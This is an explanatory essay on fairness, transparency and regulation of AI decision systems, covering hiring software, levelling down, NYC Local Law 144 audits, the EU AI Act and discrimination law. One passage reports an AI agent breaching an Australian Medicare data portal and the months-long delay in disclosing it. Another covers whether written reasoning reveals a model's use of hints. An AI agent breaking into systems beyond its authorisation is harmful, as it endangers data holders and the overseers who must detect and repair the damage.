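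A model's written reasoning is more informative when the problem is hard. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in "CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite 'Unfaithfulness'" (2025) that a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but has to reason in writing to use a complicated one. When METR made the hints complicated enough, the models' reasoning almost always showed that they had used the hints. This helps people who want to catch a model planning something elaborate, but it helps less in hiring, where a model can slightly prefer one kind of name without having to reason about it.

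All these experiments used models that companies have since replaced, so the percentages may be different now, but the method works on any model. A company that wants to know whether sex affects its rankings should change the applicants' sex and run the ranking again before it relies on the model's explanation of its rankings.

### Telling people what happened

Model cards and explanations do not cover what a company does after it releases a system. In June 2026, an AI agent from OpenAI breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September. The newsletter *AI oversight emerges as labs ask, Washington resists* (Linford, 2026) reported the delay that month. Information Age reported in November that the prime minister had called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

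Even a thorough model card published by OpenAI in May could not have described a breach in June. The portal's operators most needed to know about the breach, because they could have looked for damage and closed the way in. If OpenAI knew early on, it kept them from doing so for months by not telling them. If OpenAI found out late, it had nothing to disclose before then because it had not been watching its agent closely enough, and a company has to keep track of its conduct before it can be open about it.

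In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Using the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Readers could see METR's conclusion but not most of the evidence it had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted that evidence, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

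Readers did learn that evidence was missing, which is better than having it left out without notice. METR also judged that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anyone who relied on that report would have got the wrong impression from a document that looked complete, and they could find this out only because METR had seen data they had not.

### Seeing a system and holding someone to account

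Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in "Seeing without Knowing" (2018) that people expect too much of transparency. They described the ideal as a belief that seeing inside a system lets people understand it, and that understanding it lets them govern it. They thought both steps could fail, because people can look at a system's code or data without understanding how it behaves, and can understand it without having the power to change it.

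Ananny and Crawford listed ten limits of transparency, several of which apply to the hiring company. It could publish so much that nobody finds the important part, or publish an accurate description that goes out of date when the vendor updates the software. It could also tell the applicant everything and leave her to deal with it alone, as if information were all she needed. They added that if people see wrongdoing and nothing changes, they may become cynical. They recommended looking *across* a system as well as inside it, at the people and institutions around it, which would include the recruiter who stops reading at 200.

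The natural reply is that nobody can be held to account for something nobody else knows about. Australia's government could not question OpenAI about the breach until it had heard of it. Disclosure can also change conduct without any formal penalty. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a published audit which found that commercial face-recognition products made more mistakes with darker-skinned women. When researchers later retested the products, the companies named in the audit had substantially reduced those errors, but a company it did not name had not.

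Ananny and Crawford could accept all of this, since they argued that transparency is not enough. The reply is also slightly too strong, because people do not always need to see inside a system to hold its owner responsible. A court can make a restaurant pay for poisoning its customers without understanding the recipe, as long as it knows that they fell ill and where they had eaten. The rejected applicant may not need the software's code to make a complaint, but she needs to know that software ranked her and that it ranks women like her too low. By this standard, companies have put a lot of work into explaining how their systems work and rather little into reporting results and mistakes.

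### Good reasons for secrecy

Keeping some information secret protects other people. The hiring company could publish all 2,000 applications to show that its ranking was fair, but that would be a serious breach of the applicants' privacy. One of the developers interviewed for *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* said that finding out who was accountable for a failure could require sensitive information that the parties wanted to keep private. In such cases, an investigator can see the records and publish only the findings.

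Security is another good reason to withhold information, but only until the weakness is fixed. Before then, a detailed account of how the agent got into the Medicare portal could have helped criminals do the same. That risk would justify keeping the method from the public, but not keeping the breach from the people who had to fix the weakness.

Companies also worry that people will game a system once they know how it works. If the hiring company announced that its software rewards the phrase "team leader", applicants would add it whether or not they had led a team. The worry is reasonable, although a measure that anyone can satisfy by typing two words was a bad one to begin with. Gaming is little concern when a requirement can't easily be faked, such as a nursing qualification. Publishing that requirement would save unqualified people from applying.

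Commercial secrets are harder to judge because a company gains from calling something secret. A developer that spent millions on a training method has a fair claim to keep it from competitors, but a weaker claim to hide how often its product makes mistakes about people. The EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that a trade secret does not justify a blanket refusal to explain an automated decision. Under the ruling, the company must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides what the person affected may see.

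Anthropic's reason for its redactions is more unusual because it appeals to everyone's safety. If the evidence would have shown other companies how to develop AI faster, publishing it might have made a dangerous race worse. But the redactions would also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and readers can't tell how much each motive mattered without seeing what the company removed. METR's access reduces this problem, and it would shrink further if someone other than Anthropic decided what to redact, as a court does with trade secrets.

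None of these reasons would justify telling applicants nothing. The hiring company might keep the exact weights in its formula secret to prevent gaming, and it should keep other people's applications private. It could still tell the woman that software ranked her, that the two-year gap lowered her ranking by 300 places, that nobody read her application, and who to contact if the gap is a mistake.

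## Can a development team bring about equality?

The hiring company could tell the rejected woman all of this, and she might agree that it was true. She did spend two years out of work, because her father was ill and nobody else could look after him, so she has no mistake to report. She objects to being ranked 300 places lower for caring for a relative, and an accurate explanation doesn't change her ranking.

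Equality concerns people's standing and opportunities in society, so a hiring system can affect it without having much control over it. Philosophers and lawyers also use the word for several different aims, and the team would have to do different things to pursue each one.

### Same rules, fair starts and equal standing

Formal equality means treating like cases alike, an idea that goes back to Aristotle. The hiring team would apply one standard to everybody and ignore sex. If men also lose 300 places for a gap, the woman has no complaint. Green (2022) shows the weakness of this idea in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, using the example of American college admissions. A college that judged everyone by grades and test scores would treat like applicants alike, but also pass on the effects of the worse schooling that many Black students received.

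Substantive equality means correcting for unequal starting points. The team would ask why more women than men have gaps, and whether gaps have anything to do with ability. It might ignore gaps, or ask the company to train people who couldn't afford unpaid internships. Substantive equality sometimes requires treating people differently, which is why affirmative action is controversial.

Relational equality means that nobody has a lower standing than anybody else. Its best-known defender, Elizabeth Anderson, argued in "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999) that egalitarians had become too interested in compensating people for bad luck. She imagined a state board sending money to unattractive people, with a letter regretting that nobody wanted their company. They would be richer, but the state would have insulted them. The hiring company could insult the woman in the same way by giving her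 back her 300 places with a note saying that it makes allowances for weaker candidates.

A team that took Anderson seriously would ask whether applicants can answer back, whether the process humiliates them, and whether they have to accept whatever the employer offers. *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (Fish and Stark, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show how a job market could fail by this standard and still pass the usual fairness tests. In the model, an employer offers a candidate low pay because it expects other employers to do the same. The others reason in the same way, so she never gets a better offer. No employer dislikes her, and she may be as skilled as anyone. If employers treat all candidates this badly, comparing men with women will reveal nothing wrong. The model doesn't show how often this happens.

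### Making everyone equally badly off

Suppose a medical test finds 900 of every 1,000 cancers in one group of patients and 700 of every 1,000 in another. Its designers could equalise the true positive rates by making the test find only 700 in the first group too. Philosophers call this levelling down, because 200 more people would go undiagnosed and nobody would gain.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many fairness methods level down without anyone deciding that they should. These methods usually select the most accurate model that gives the groups equal results. Changing the model's least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such predictions. The software therefore changes some of them from "low risk" to "high risk" in the second group, which finds more cancers, and some from "high risk" to "low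 risk" in the first group, which misses more.

The test might end up finding 800 cancers in each group, a hundred fewer than before in the first and a hundred more in the second. Patients don't compete for a correct diagnosis, so the second group could have gained without the first group losing. The usual way of reporting fairness also hides these losses, because a report that the gap has fallen from 20 points to zero would be true whether the test now finds 900 cancers in each group or 700.

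Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Results improved for the worse-off group but got worse for the better-off group. This is milder than the example in which nobody gains, and the drop alone doesn't show that it was avoidable. They also cite a more worrying study of image recognition by Zietlow and colleagues. Most of the fairness methods it tested narrowed the gap between groups but found fewer true cases, on average, in every group.

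*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found levelling down in a system that millions of people use. After a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta began adjusting who sees housing adverts on its platforms, to bring the audience's mix of sexes and races closer to that of the people eligible to see them. The researchers made 36 comparisons between identical adverts run with and without the adjustment. The adjustment made the audiences more balanced, but the adverts reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average. The researchers examined the effect on each group for one advert. In four of its six comparisons, the adjusted advert reached fewer people in both groups.

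In tests, splitting an advert's budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women usually reached more people in every group than Meta's method did. Much of the loss in reach under Meta's method was therefore avoidable in these tests, but each had a budget of only $20 and lasted a day, so larger campaigns might turn out differently.

### Is there anything good about 700 and 700?

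Anyone who thinks equality is good in itself seems committed to saying that the levelled-down cancer test is better in one way. Derek Parfit, the philosopher who named the levelling down objection, pointed out that if some people are already blind, such a person must also see something good in blinding everyone else. Many people find that absurd, because they think nothing can be better unless it is better for somebody.

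Larry Temkin, who defends equality, denies this. If cruel people lived happily while kind people suffered, many of us would think it more just for the cruel to be less happy, even if that did nothing for the kind. If justice can improve without benefiting anyone, perhaps equality can too. Nearly all egalitarians also value things other than equality, so they can say that finding 700 cancers in both groups is better for equality but much worse overall. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that most egalitarians hold several values. Their argument is a strong objection to software that pursues equal rates without counting the missed cancers, but it doesn't refute the view that equality is good in itself.

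Temkin's view is also easier to accept for some advantages than for others. A patient whose cancer was found gains no power over one whose cancer was missed. But someone who could afford an unpaid internship gets ahead of someone who couldn't, so giving internships less weight helps the person who couldn't.

Levelling down can also express respect or contempt, a difference that an equality metric would not measure. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how the city of Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than let Black and white residents share them. Everybody lost access, but the city had shown its Black residents that it would rather have no pools than let them in. In Benton County, Oregon, officials stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state's dispute over same-sex marriage was resolved. Everybody lost something there too, but gay and lesbian residents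 understood the decision as support.

For medical tests, Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend setting a minimum that the test must meet for every group, which gives designers no reason to make the test worse for anyone. *OxonFair* (2024) describes a toolkit that can enforce such a minimum. In one example, a model must find at least 70 per cent of the true cases in each group. Meeting a minimum usually means accepting more false alarms. The original cancer test would pass a 70 per cent minimum even though it misses three times as many cancers in the second group as in the first.

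*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a separate minimum for each group. If the minimums were 900 and 700, the designers could close the gap only by finding more cancers in the second group. This seems the best of the proposals, though it doesn't include a method for finding those additional cancers.

### When there are only 200 places

Hiring is different because the recruiter reads only 200 applications. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes avoidable levelling down from the losses caused by a limited number of places. Suppose that 100 of the men and 100 of the women who applied can do the job. The table shows three ways to equalise their chances.

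| | Capable men in the top 200 | Capable women in the top 200 | Other applicants in the top 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| Sharing the places | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Levelling down | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| Levelling up | 90 | 90 | 20 |

If the team shares the places, ten capable women get places that would have gone to ten capable men. This may be the best it can do if the software can't recognise any more capable people. If the team levels down, 20 capable men lose their places to people who can't do the job, and the women gain nothing. Levelling up would be best for both the company and the applicants, but it requires better information. All three approaches would satisfy the same fairness metric, so the team should tell its managers how many people in each group gained or lost.

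Even levelling up would help only people who were already capable and had applied. Someone who left school early because her family needed the money isn't in the table.

### When the cause is outside the software

*Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young, 2003) describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. Rents near her job are too high, so she spends her savings on a car to widen her search. She finds a flat she can just afford, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has. Sandy may become homeless although nobody she dealt with broke a rule or wished her harm. Young calls this structural injustice, which arises when many people pursue their own aims within accepted rules and together leave others exposed to domination or deprived of the means to develop their abilities.

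If the landlord had used software to predict which tenants would fall behind on rent, the software might have rejected Sandy, and its prediction might have been correct. Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022) draws on Young to argue that work on algorithmic fairness misses this kind of injustice because it focuses on how a system distributes benefits and burdens. A lender or landlord can distribute them by a defensible rule without changing the reasons people are poor.

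Green imagines a tool that predicts perfectly which defendants will reoffend. In the Florida records behind the COMPAS dispute, a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants had reoffended. A perfect tool would have labelled exactly the people who reoffended as high-risk. It would have made no errors about either group, so comparing error rates would have revealed no problem. Courts that jailed high-risk defendants before trial would still have jailed a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants. Green attributes the difference in reoffending to past and present discrimination, and thinks the tool would punish Black communities for conditions others imposed on them.

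Lin and Chen's *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (2022) describes AI bias in medicine as a structural injustice that arises when AI systems combine with other social factors to worsen existing inequalities. Suppose developers improve a cancer test until it finds 90 per cent of cancers in each of two groups. If 900 of every 1,000 people with cancer in the first group get to a clinic, but only 600 in the second, the test will find 810 cancers in the first group and 540 in the second. The developers can't close that gap by changing the model, because it comes from fewer people in the second group getting to a clinic.

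So the objection is right that a team can't, by adjusting a model, remove disadvantages that come from housing, schooling or policing. But software can become part of the structure. If every landlord in the city bought the same screening program, its developers would have considerable influence over where Sandy could live. Young argued that people who play a part in such processes share a responsibility to work with others to change them, even if they are not to blame.

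### What a team can still do

A team can choose what its system predicts. "Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines software that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The software predicted how much patients would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. The health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, the bias fell by 84 per cent. The change stopped the software from treating low spending as good health, though it didn't make the health system's spending fair. The hiring team could do something similar by replacing "stayed two years" with a better measure of a good employee.

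A team can also refuse to build a system. In their report for the Atlantic Council, Basl and Sandler say that justice may sometimes require people not to use AI even when it would be more accurate. They give the example of trial by jury, which a society might keep even if a machine were better at identifying the guilty. Refusing keeps the team from doing wrong itself, but the customer may go to another supplier. A refusal is more likely to change the outcome if many developers join in, or if nobody else can do the work.

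Sometimes a team can keep a system's prediction but change how it is used. A defendant whom a court considers likely to reoffend could get practical support instead of being jailed. Green cites American programmes that do this, and says they have improved defendants' lives and reduced reoffending. He also mentions software that helps states clear old criminal records, which could make it easier for people to get jobs. Mistakes usually matter less when a system offers help, because people who don't need it can refuse. However, a team can rarely make such changes unless a court or government is willing to pay for the support. The help can also be insulting, as in Anderson's imaginary letters.

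Finally, an unequal system may be less unequal than the people it replaces. In "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York records to simulate letting an algorithm decide which defendants to jail before trial. They estimated that it could jail about 40 per cent fewer people without more defendants missing their court dates, and could also reduce racial disparities. That would matter a great deal to the people who could go home, even if the algorithm did nothing about the causes of crime.

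This is a good reply to anyone who would reject every system that leaves injustice in place, but the result came from a simulation, and Green notes that real risk tools have not reliably reduced crime. The comparison with existing practice also leaves out other reforms. Green points out that several places stopped jailing people before trial for minor and non-violent offences and saw no increase in reoffending. An algorithm should have to do better than that policy as well as better than the judges.

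### What do people on benefits want?

Developers who want to help disadvantaged people may assume they know what those people would choose. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) tested this assumption in three studies with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain.

The first study surveyed 987 Americans, a fifth of whom were on welfare. Participants imagined that a public servant would take eight weeks to decide on an application, while an AI program would be one to six weeks faster but wrongly reject 5 to 30 per cent more people. They rated each of the 36 combinations of speed and error from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some participants answered for themselves, and others tried to answer as a member of the other group would.

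On average, people would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. But people on welfare scored the AI 5.9 points lower on average than other people did. People not on welfare overestimated the claimants' scores by 6.4 points.

In the second study, about half of the 1,462 participants in Britain received Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. Claimants' scores were again lower, by 5.7 points. This time the researchers paid participants a small bonus for each accurate guess about the other group. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness to use AI, by 4.2 points, while claimants' guesses about non-claimants were roughly right. The researchers found no good evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they knew someone on benefits or had claimed other benefits themselves.

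In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Speed mattered about half as much to claimants as to non-claimants. A well-meaning official might have expected the opposite, since claimants are waiting for the money.

These differences are modest. *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a summary from the Max Planck Society, where two of the researchers work, refers to a "fundamental rejection" of AI among those affected, which is too strong for a gap of six points on a hundred-point scale. Participants answered hypothetical questions online in 2022 and 2024, and almost all the questions described an AI that made more mistakes than people do. The results therefore can't show whether claimants would object to an AI that made fewer.

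Dong and colleagues' results are a good reason not to rely on developers' empathy or on a poll of the whole population. In a country where one person in five is on welfare, a government that followed average opinion would mostly be following people who will never use the system. Dong and colleagues also told some of the British participants that claimants could appeal to a human being. The participants believed this, but it made no statistically significant difference to their preferences, so a team can't assume that adding an appeal will win people over.

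### A hearing or a say?

Dong and colleagues recommend involving potential claimants in the design of such systems. How much this would help depends on what the claimants can change. In "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969), the American planner Sherry Arnstein distinguished consultation from real power. Officials who consult people may listen carefully and then do what they had planned. People have power only if they can negotiate, run part of a programme or stop it. Amsterdam's Participation Council could win changes to Smart Check but couldn't stop it, so by her standard it had more than a token role, though little real power.

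Being heard still has some value. Naudts (2024) builds on Young's account of democracy to propose ways for people to express their needs and experiences in digital systems and have others recognise them. This is part of relational equality, because people who must explain themselves to you are treating you as someone who matters. But if the hiring company asks applicants for advice, ignores it and then advertises that it consulted them, the applicants may be worse off than if it had never asked.

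Some projects have given participants more influence. In "WeBuildAI" (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with an American charity that distributes donated food. Donors, volunteers, staff and organisations that received the food each helped to build a model of how they would share it out, and the models then voted on where each donation should go. But the people who would eat the food took part only through the organisations that served them, and the participants' decisions covered how an algorithm should share out food but not the causes of hunger.

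The strongest power is the right to refuse a system. Individuals could have it if applicants could ask for a human decision without losing their place in the queue. This would help someone who distrusts software, although the human might be more biased. It would not help people who object to the system's effects on everyone. Blocking the system for everyone would require giving that power to a group, and somebody would have to decide who belongs to the group. Current claimants might reject a program that would have found thousands of people who are entitled to benefits but have never applied. A council of fifteen can't easily represent those people, who don't yet know that the decision concerns them.

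Even without a veto, a council could have useful powers, such as the right to see test results, hire its own expert, delay a launch and receive a written answer to each objection. It should also hear about a project early enough that stopping it would cost little.

The hiring team can't grant most of these powers. Its members can invite rejected applicants to a meeting, pay them for their time and write down what they say. But if the applicants ask the company to stop using the software, the decision belongs to managers who bought it to save money and don't have to attend the meeting.

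## Do law and outside audit supply what practice lacks?

Managers who skip a meeting with rejected applicants would find it harder to ignore a court summons. Lawmakers can also make a company test its software, pay an outsider to check it and publish the outsider's findings. In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require all this for commercial hiring software, so there is now some evidence of what such a law achieves.

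### What New York requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from screening applicants with certain kinds of software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and, at least ten business days before using the software, tell applicants who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of noncompliant use is a separate violation.

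The notice has to include instructions for requesting another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. The woman with the two-year gap would learn in advance that software was going to rank her, but nobody would have to tell her afterwards that the gap had lowered her ranking by 300 places.

### A ratio with no pass mark

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios:

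impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the hiring company, and 110 men and 90 women reach the top 200. The selection rates are 11 per cent for men and 9 per cent for women, so the women's impact ratio is 9 ÷ 11, or 0.82, and the men's is 1. The auditor makes the same calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women.

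American agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no threshold. According to the city's guidance, the law requires no specific action whatever the audit results, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144.

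A threshold of 0.8 would not have protected the women in the hiring example either. There, 90 of the 100 capable men and 70 of the 100 capable women reached the top 200, along with 40 other people. If those 40 were half men and half women, the totals would be the same 110 men and 90 women. Software that overlooks capable women three times as often as capable men can satisfy the four-fifths rule because the impact ratio does not measure who can do the job.

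The calculation is different for software that scores applicants. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. But a recruiter may read only the top tenth of applications. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied and 500 of each scored above the median, the impact ratio would be a perfect 1, even if 150 of the top 200 applicants were men.

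In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 bias audits they could find from the law's first sixteen months. In 53 per cent of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

The other ratios may be less reassuring than they look, because 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If another 200 people had applied to the hiring company without giving their sex, and all were women who were unsuccessful, the women's selection rate would fall to 7.5 per cent and their impact ratio to 0.68. When Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of worst-case assumption for each group, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the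 figure was 28 per cent.

An employer with too few records may use test data instead, and the city has set no requirements for that data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator, which can't show anything about the software. One auditor passed tools even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed one.

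### The employer decides whether the law applies

Local Law 144 covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rule, software does this when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The hiring company rejects 1,800 people on the ranking alone, so the law covers its software. If the company gave the ranking 40 per cent of the weight, relevant experience 40 per cent and a written test 20 per cent, it could argue that the law did not apply.

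Two employers can therefore use the same software but have different duties. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as if they were looking for work. They had up to half an hour for each employer, and found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Many of the pages they went through were privacy policies and diversity statements that contained neither.

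The other employers did not necessarily break the law. They may not have used such software, or may have decided that the law did not cover it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell a company that is breaking the rules from one to which the rules don't apply. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

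Some employers may have had audits and hidden them. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A company's lawyers could reasonably advise against publishing, because a low impact ratio on a public website could help anyone who wants to sue. Wright and colleagues calculate that a year of violations, at $1,500 a day, would cost at most $547,500, and a discrimination case could cost much more. Withholding poor results may be why only nine of the 386 impact ratios they collected were below 0.8.

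The study covered employers that hire graduates of one university, a few months after the law began to apply, but the incentive it identified does not depend on the sample. If a law requires companies to publish evidence that could be used against them, but lets them decide whether the law applies to them, the evidence they publish will probably be mostly favorable.

### One problem or seventeen

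The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which were published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

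In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt, who write for a firm that sells these bias audits, also report 17 potential violations. These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. All 32 companies were on lists of employers that had published an audit, so checking them could not reveal a company that should have published one and had not.

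The city mostly waited for complaints and received hardly any. According to DLA Piper, when the Comptroller's staff rang the city's helpline to make test complaints, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. One test caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants were also unlikely to complain, since people who never receive a notice don't know that they should have had one.

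The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints, review audits more carefully and get help from the city's technology office, but it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about. These were probably the most important recommendations, because handling complaints better achieves little when there are so few.

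The department has changed more than the law has. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, describes a department with more funding and staff that has become more aggressive under Sam Levine, a commissioner who came from the Federal Trade Commission. This concerns the department's work in general, so it is only weak evidence that employers will face more questions about hiring software. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change the duties in Local Law 144.

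### Duties in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act starts earlier than New York's law, by regulating how developers build a system. Its "high-risk" category includes software for filtering job applications, marking exams and assessing benefit claims. Several of the duties it places on developers of these systems correspond to principles that companies had already adopted voluntarily.

For fairness, developers must examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and take appropriate steps to prevent and reduce them. For transparency, they must keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and give customers instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limits. They must also design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its weaknesses, avoid trusting it too much, and overrule it. An employer that uses the system must assign this oversight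 to someone with the training and authority to do it, and must tell applicants that it is using the system.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, largely because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready.

| From | Duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on some uses, such as inferring employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons |
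| August 2025 | Documentation for general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot |
| December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses such as hiring, exams and benefits |
| August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as toys |

In December 2026 a European hiring company therefore has another year before the duties most relevant to it begin. Even then, the developer of a hiring system will normally assess its own compliance without an outside auditor. The Act requires less outside auditing than New York does, but its possible fines for breaking the high-risk rules are far larger, at up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

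The Act does not name a fairness metric or say how large a gap between groups is acceptable. It follows the EU's approach to product safety, in which lawmakers set general requirements and standards bodies work out the details. This is sensible for a law that covers both exams and border control, because the right metric depends on which mistakes hurt people most in each setting. But Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in "Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act" (2021) that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making, although they have little experience with fundamental rights and the public has little influence over them. A committee of engineers might therefore decide how much inequality between groups is acceptable, a decision that belongs to elected politicians.

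### A right to an explanation

European data protection law already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. In Case C-203/22, a customer wanted to know why an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had indicated that they were not creditworthy. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused them a contract costing €10 a month because of that assessment.

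The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that a firm had to explain to a customer the procedure and principles it had actually applied in a calculation, so that the customer could understand which personal data it had used and how. A formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The court suggested that the firm could meet the requirement by saying how far different data would have changed the result.

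To give a counterfactual explanation, the company would have to tell the rejected applicant something like "without the two-year gap, you would have ranked 300 places higher". She would find this useful despite its limits.

The right covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that seriously affect someone. A company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The court made this harder in an earlier case in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In New York an employer can avoid the law by how it describes its own procedure, whereas a European court would look at how much the software actually influenced the decision. The AI Act will add a right to an explanation for high-risk systems even when a person makes the final decision.

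An explanation gives the woman no way to challenge losing places for a gap that is real. For that, she needs discrimination law.

### Why judges have no fixed threshold

European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as sex. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Marking people down for career gaps could be indirect discrimination against women.

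Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued in "Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated" (2021) that developers cannot turn this law into a test that software runs by itself. In each case, judges must decide which group is disadvantaged, whom to compare it with, how large a difference matters, what evidence to accept, and whether the employer had a good enough reason. The Court of Justice has deliberately left these questions open so that national judges can take account of the case and local circumstances.

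A British case shows how little statistics can settle about whether a rule discriminates. Employees once had to work for an employer for two years before the law protected them from unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met this condition. The Court of Justice said in 1999 that the difference did not appear considerable, but that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for years. In 2000 most of the judges in Britain's highest court decided that the gap had been considerable, but accepted the government's justification for the rule. The women's impact ratio was 0.89, so an American employer applying the four-fifths rule would have had no reason to investigate.

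Choosing the comparison can matter even more. Suppose a company fills office and warehouse jobs with the same software.

| | Women who applied | Women accepted | Men who applied | Men accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| Warehouse | 200 | 60 (30%) | 800 | 240 (30%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 140 (14%) | 1,000 | 260 (26%) |

Women's overall impact ratio is 0.54, which looks very bad, but within each job it is 1. The within-job comparison seems fairer to the company if women preferred office jobs, but it would hide the problem if the company had shown its advertisements for warehouse jobs mainly to men.

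Wachter and colleagues think judges will need statistics more than before, because people can often see that a human rule puts them at a disadvantage, but an applicant can't see how software treats everyone else. They propose that companies routinely report "conditional demographic disparity", which compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted, both overall and within categories such as type of job. In one example, women are 54 per cent of the people rejected and 35 per cent of those accepted, but the difference disappears within each type of job. A judge would then decide which comparison matters.

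A fixed number would give companies a target rather than a reason to think about applicants. Companies can fairly complain that without one they are unsure what is legal until somebody sues, but doctors also practise without a number that tells them in advance whether they have been negligent.

### American law changes direction

American law has a similar idea, called disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements kept out many more Black workers than white ones, and the company had not shown that they were related to job performance. The Supreme Court ruled that the requirements were unlawful even if the company had not intended to discriminate. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991.

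The doctrine suits software well because a model has no intentions for a court to examine. If an employer had to prove that "stayed two years" identifies good employees, it might find that nobody had tested this.

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allows. He argued in it that the doctrine makes employers assume any difference between groups is discrimination, and so pushes them to consider race instead of judging individuals. That can happen when a company adjusts its software just to reach a ratio of 0.8. But the doctrine does not forbid every difference, because an employer can defend a requirement that is necessary for the job.

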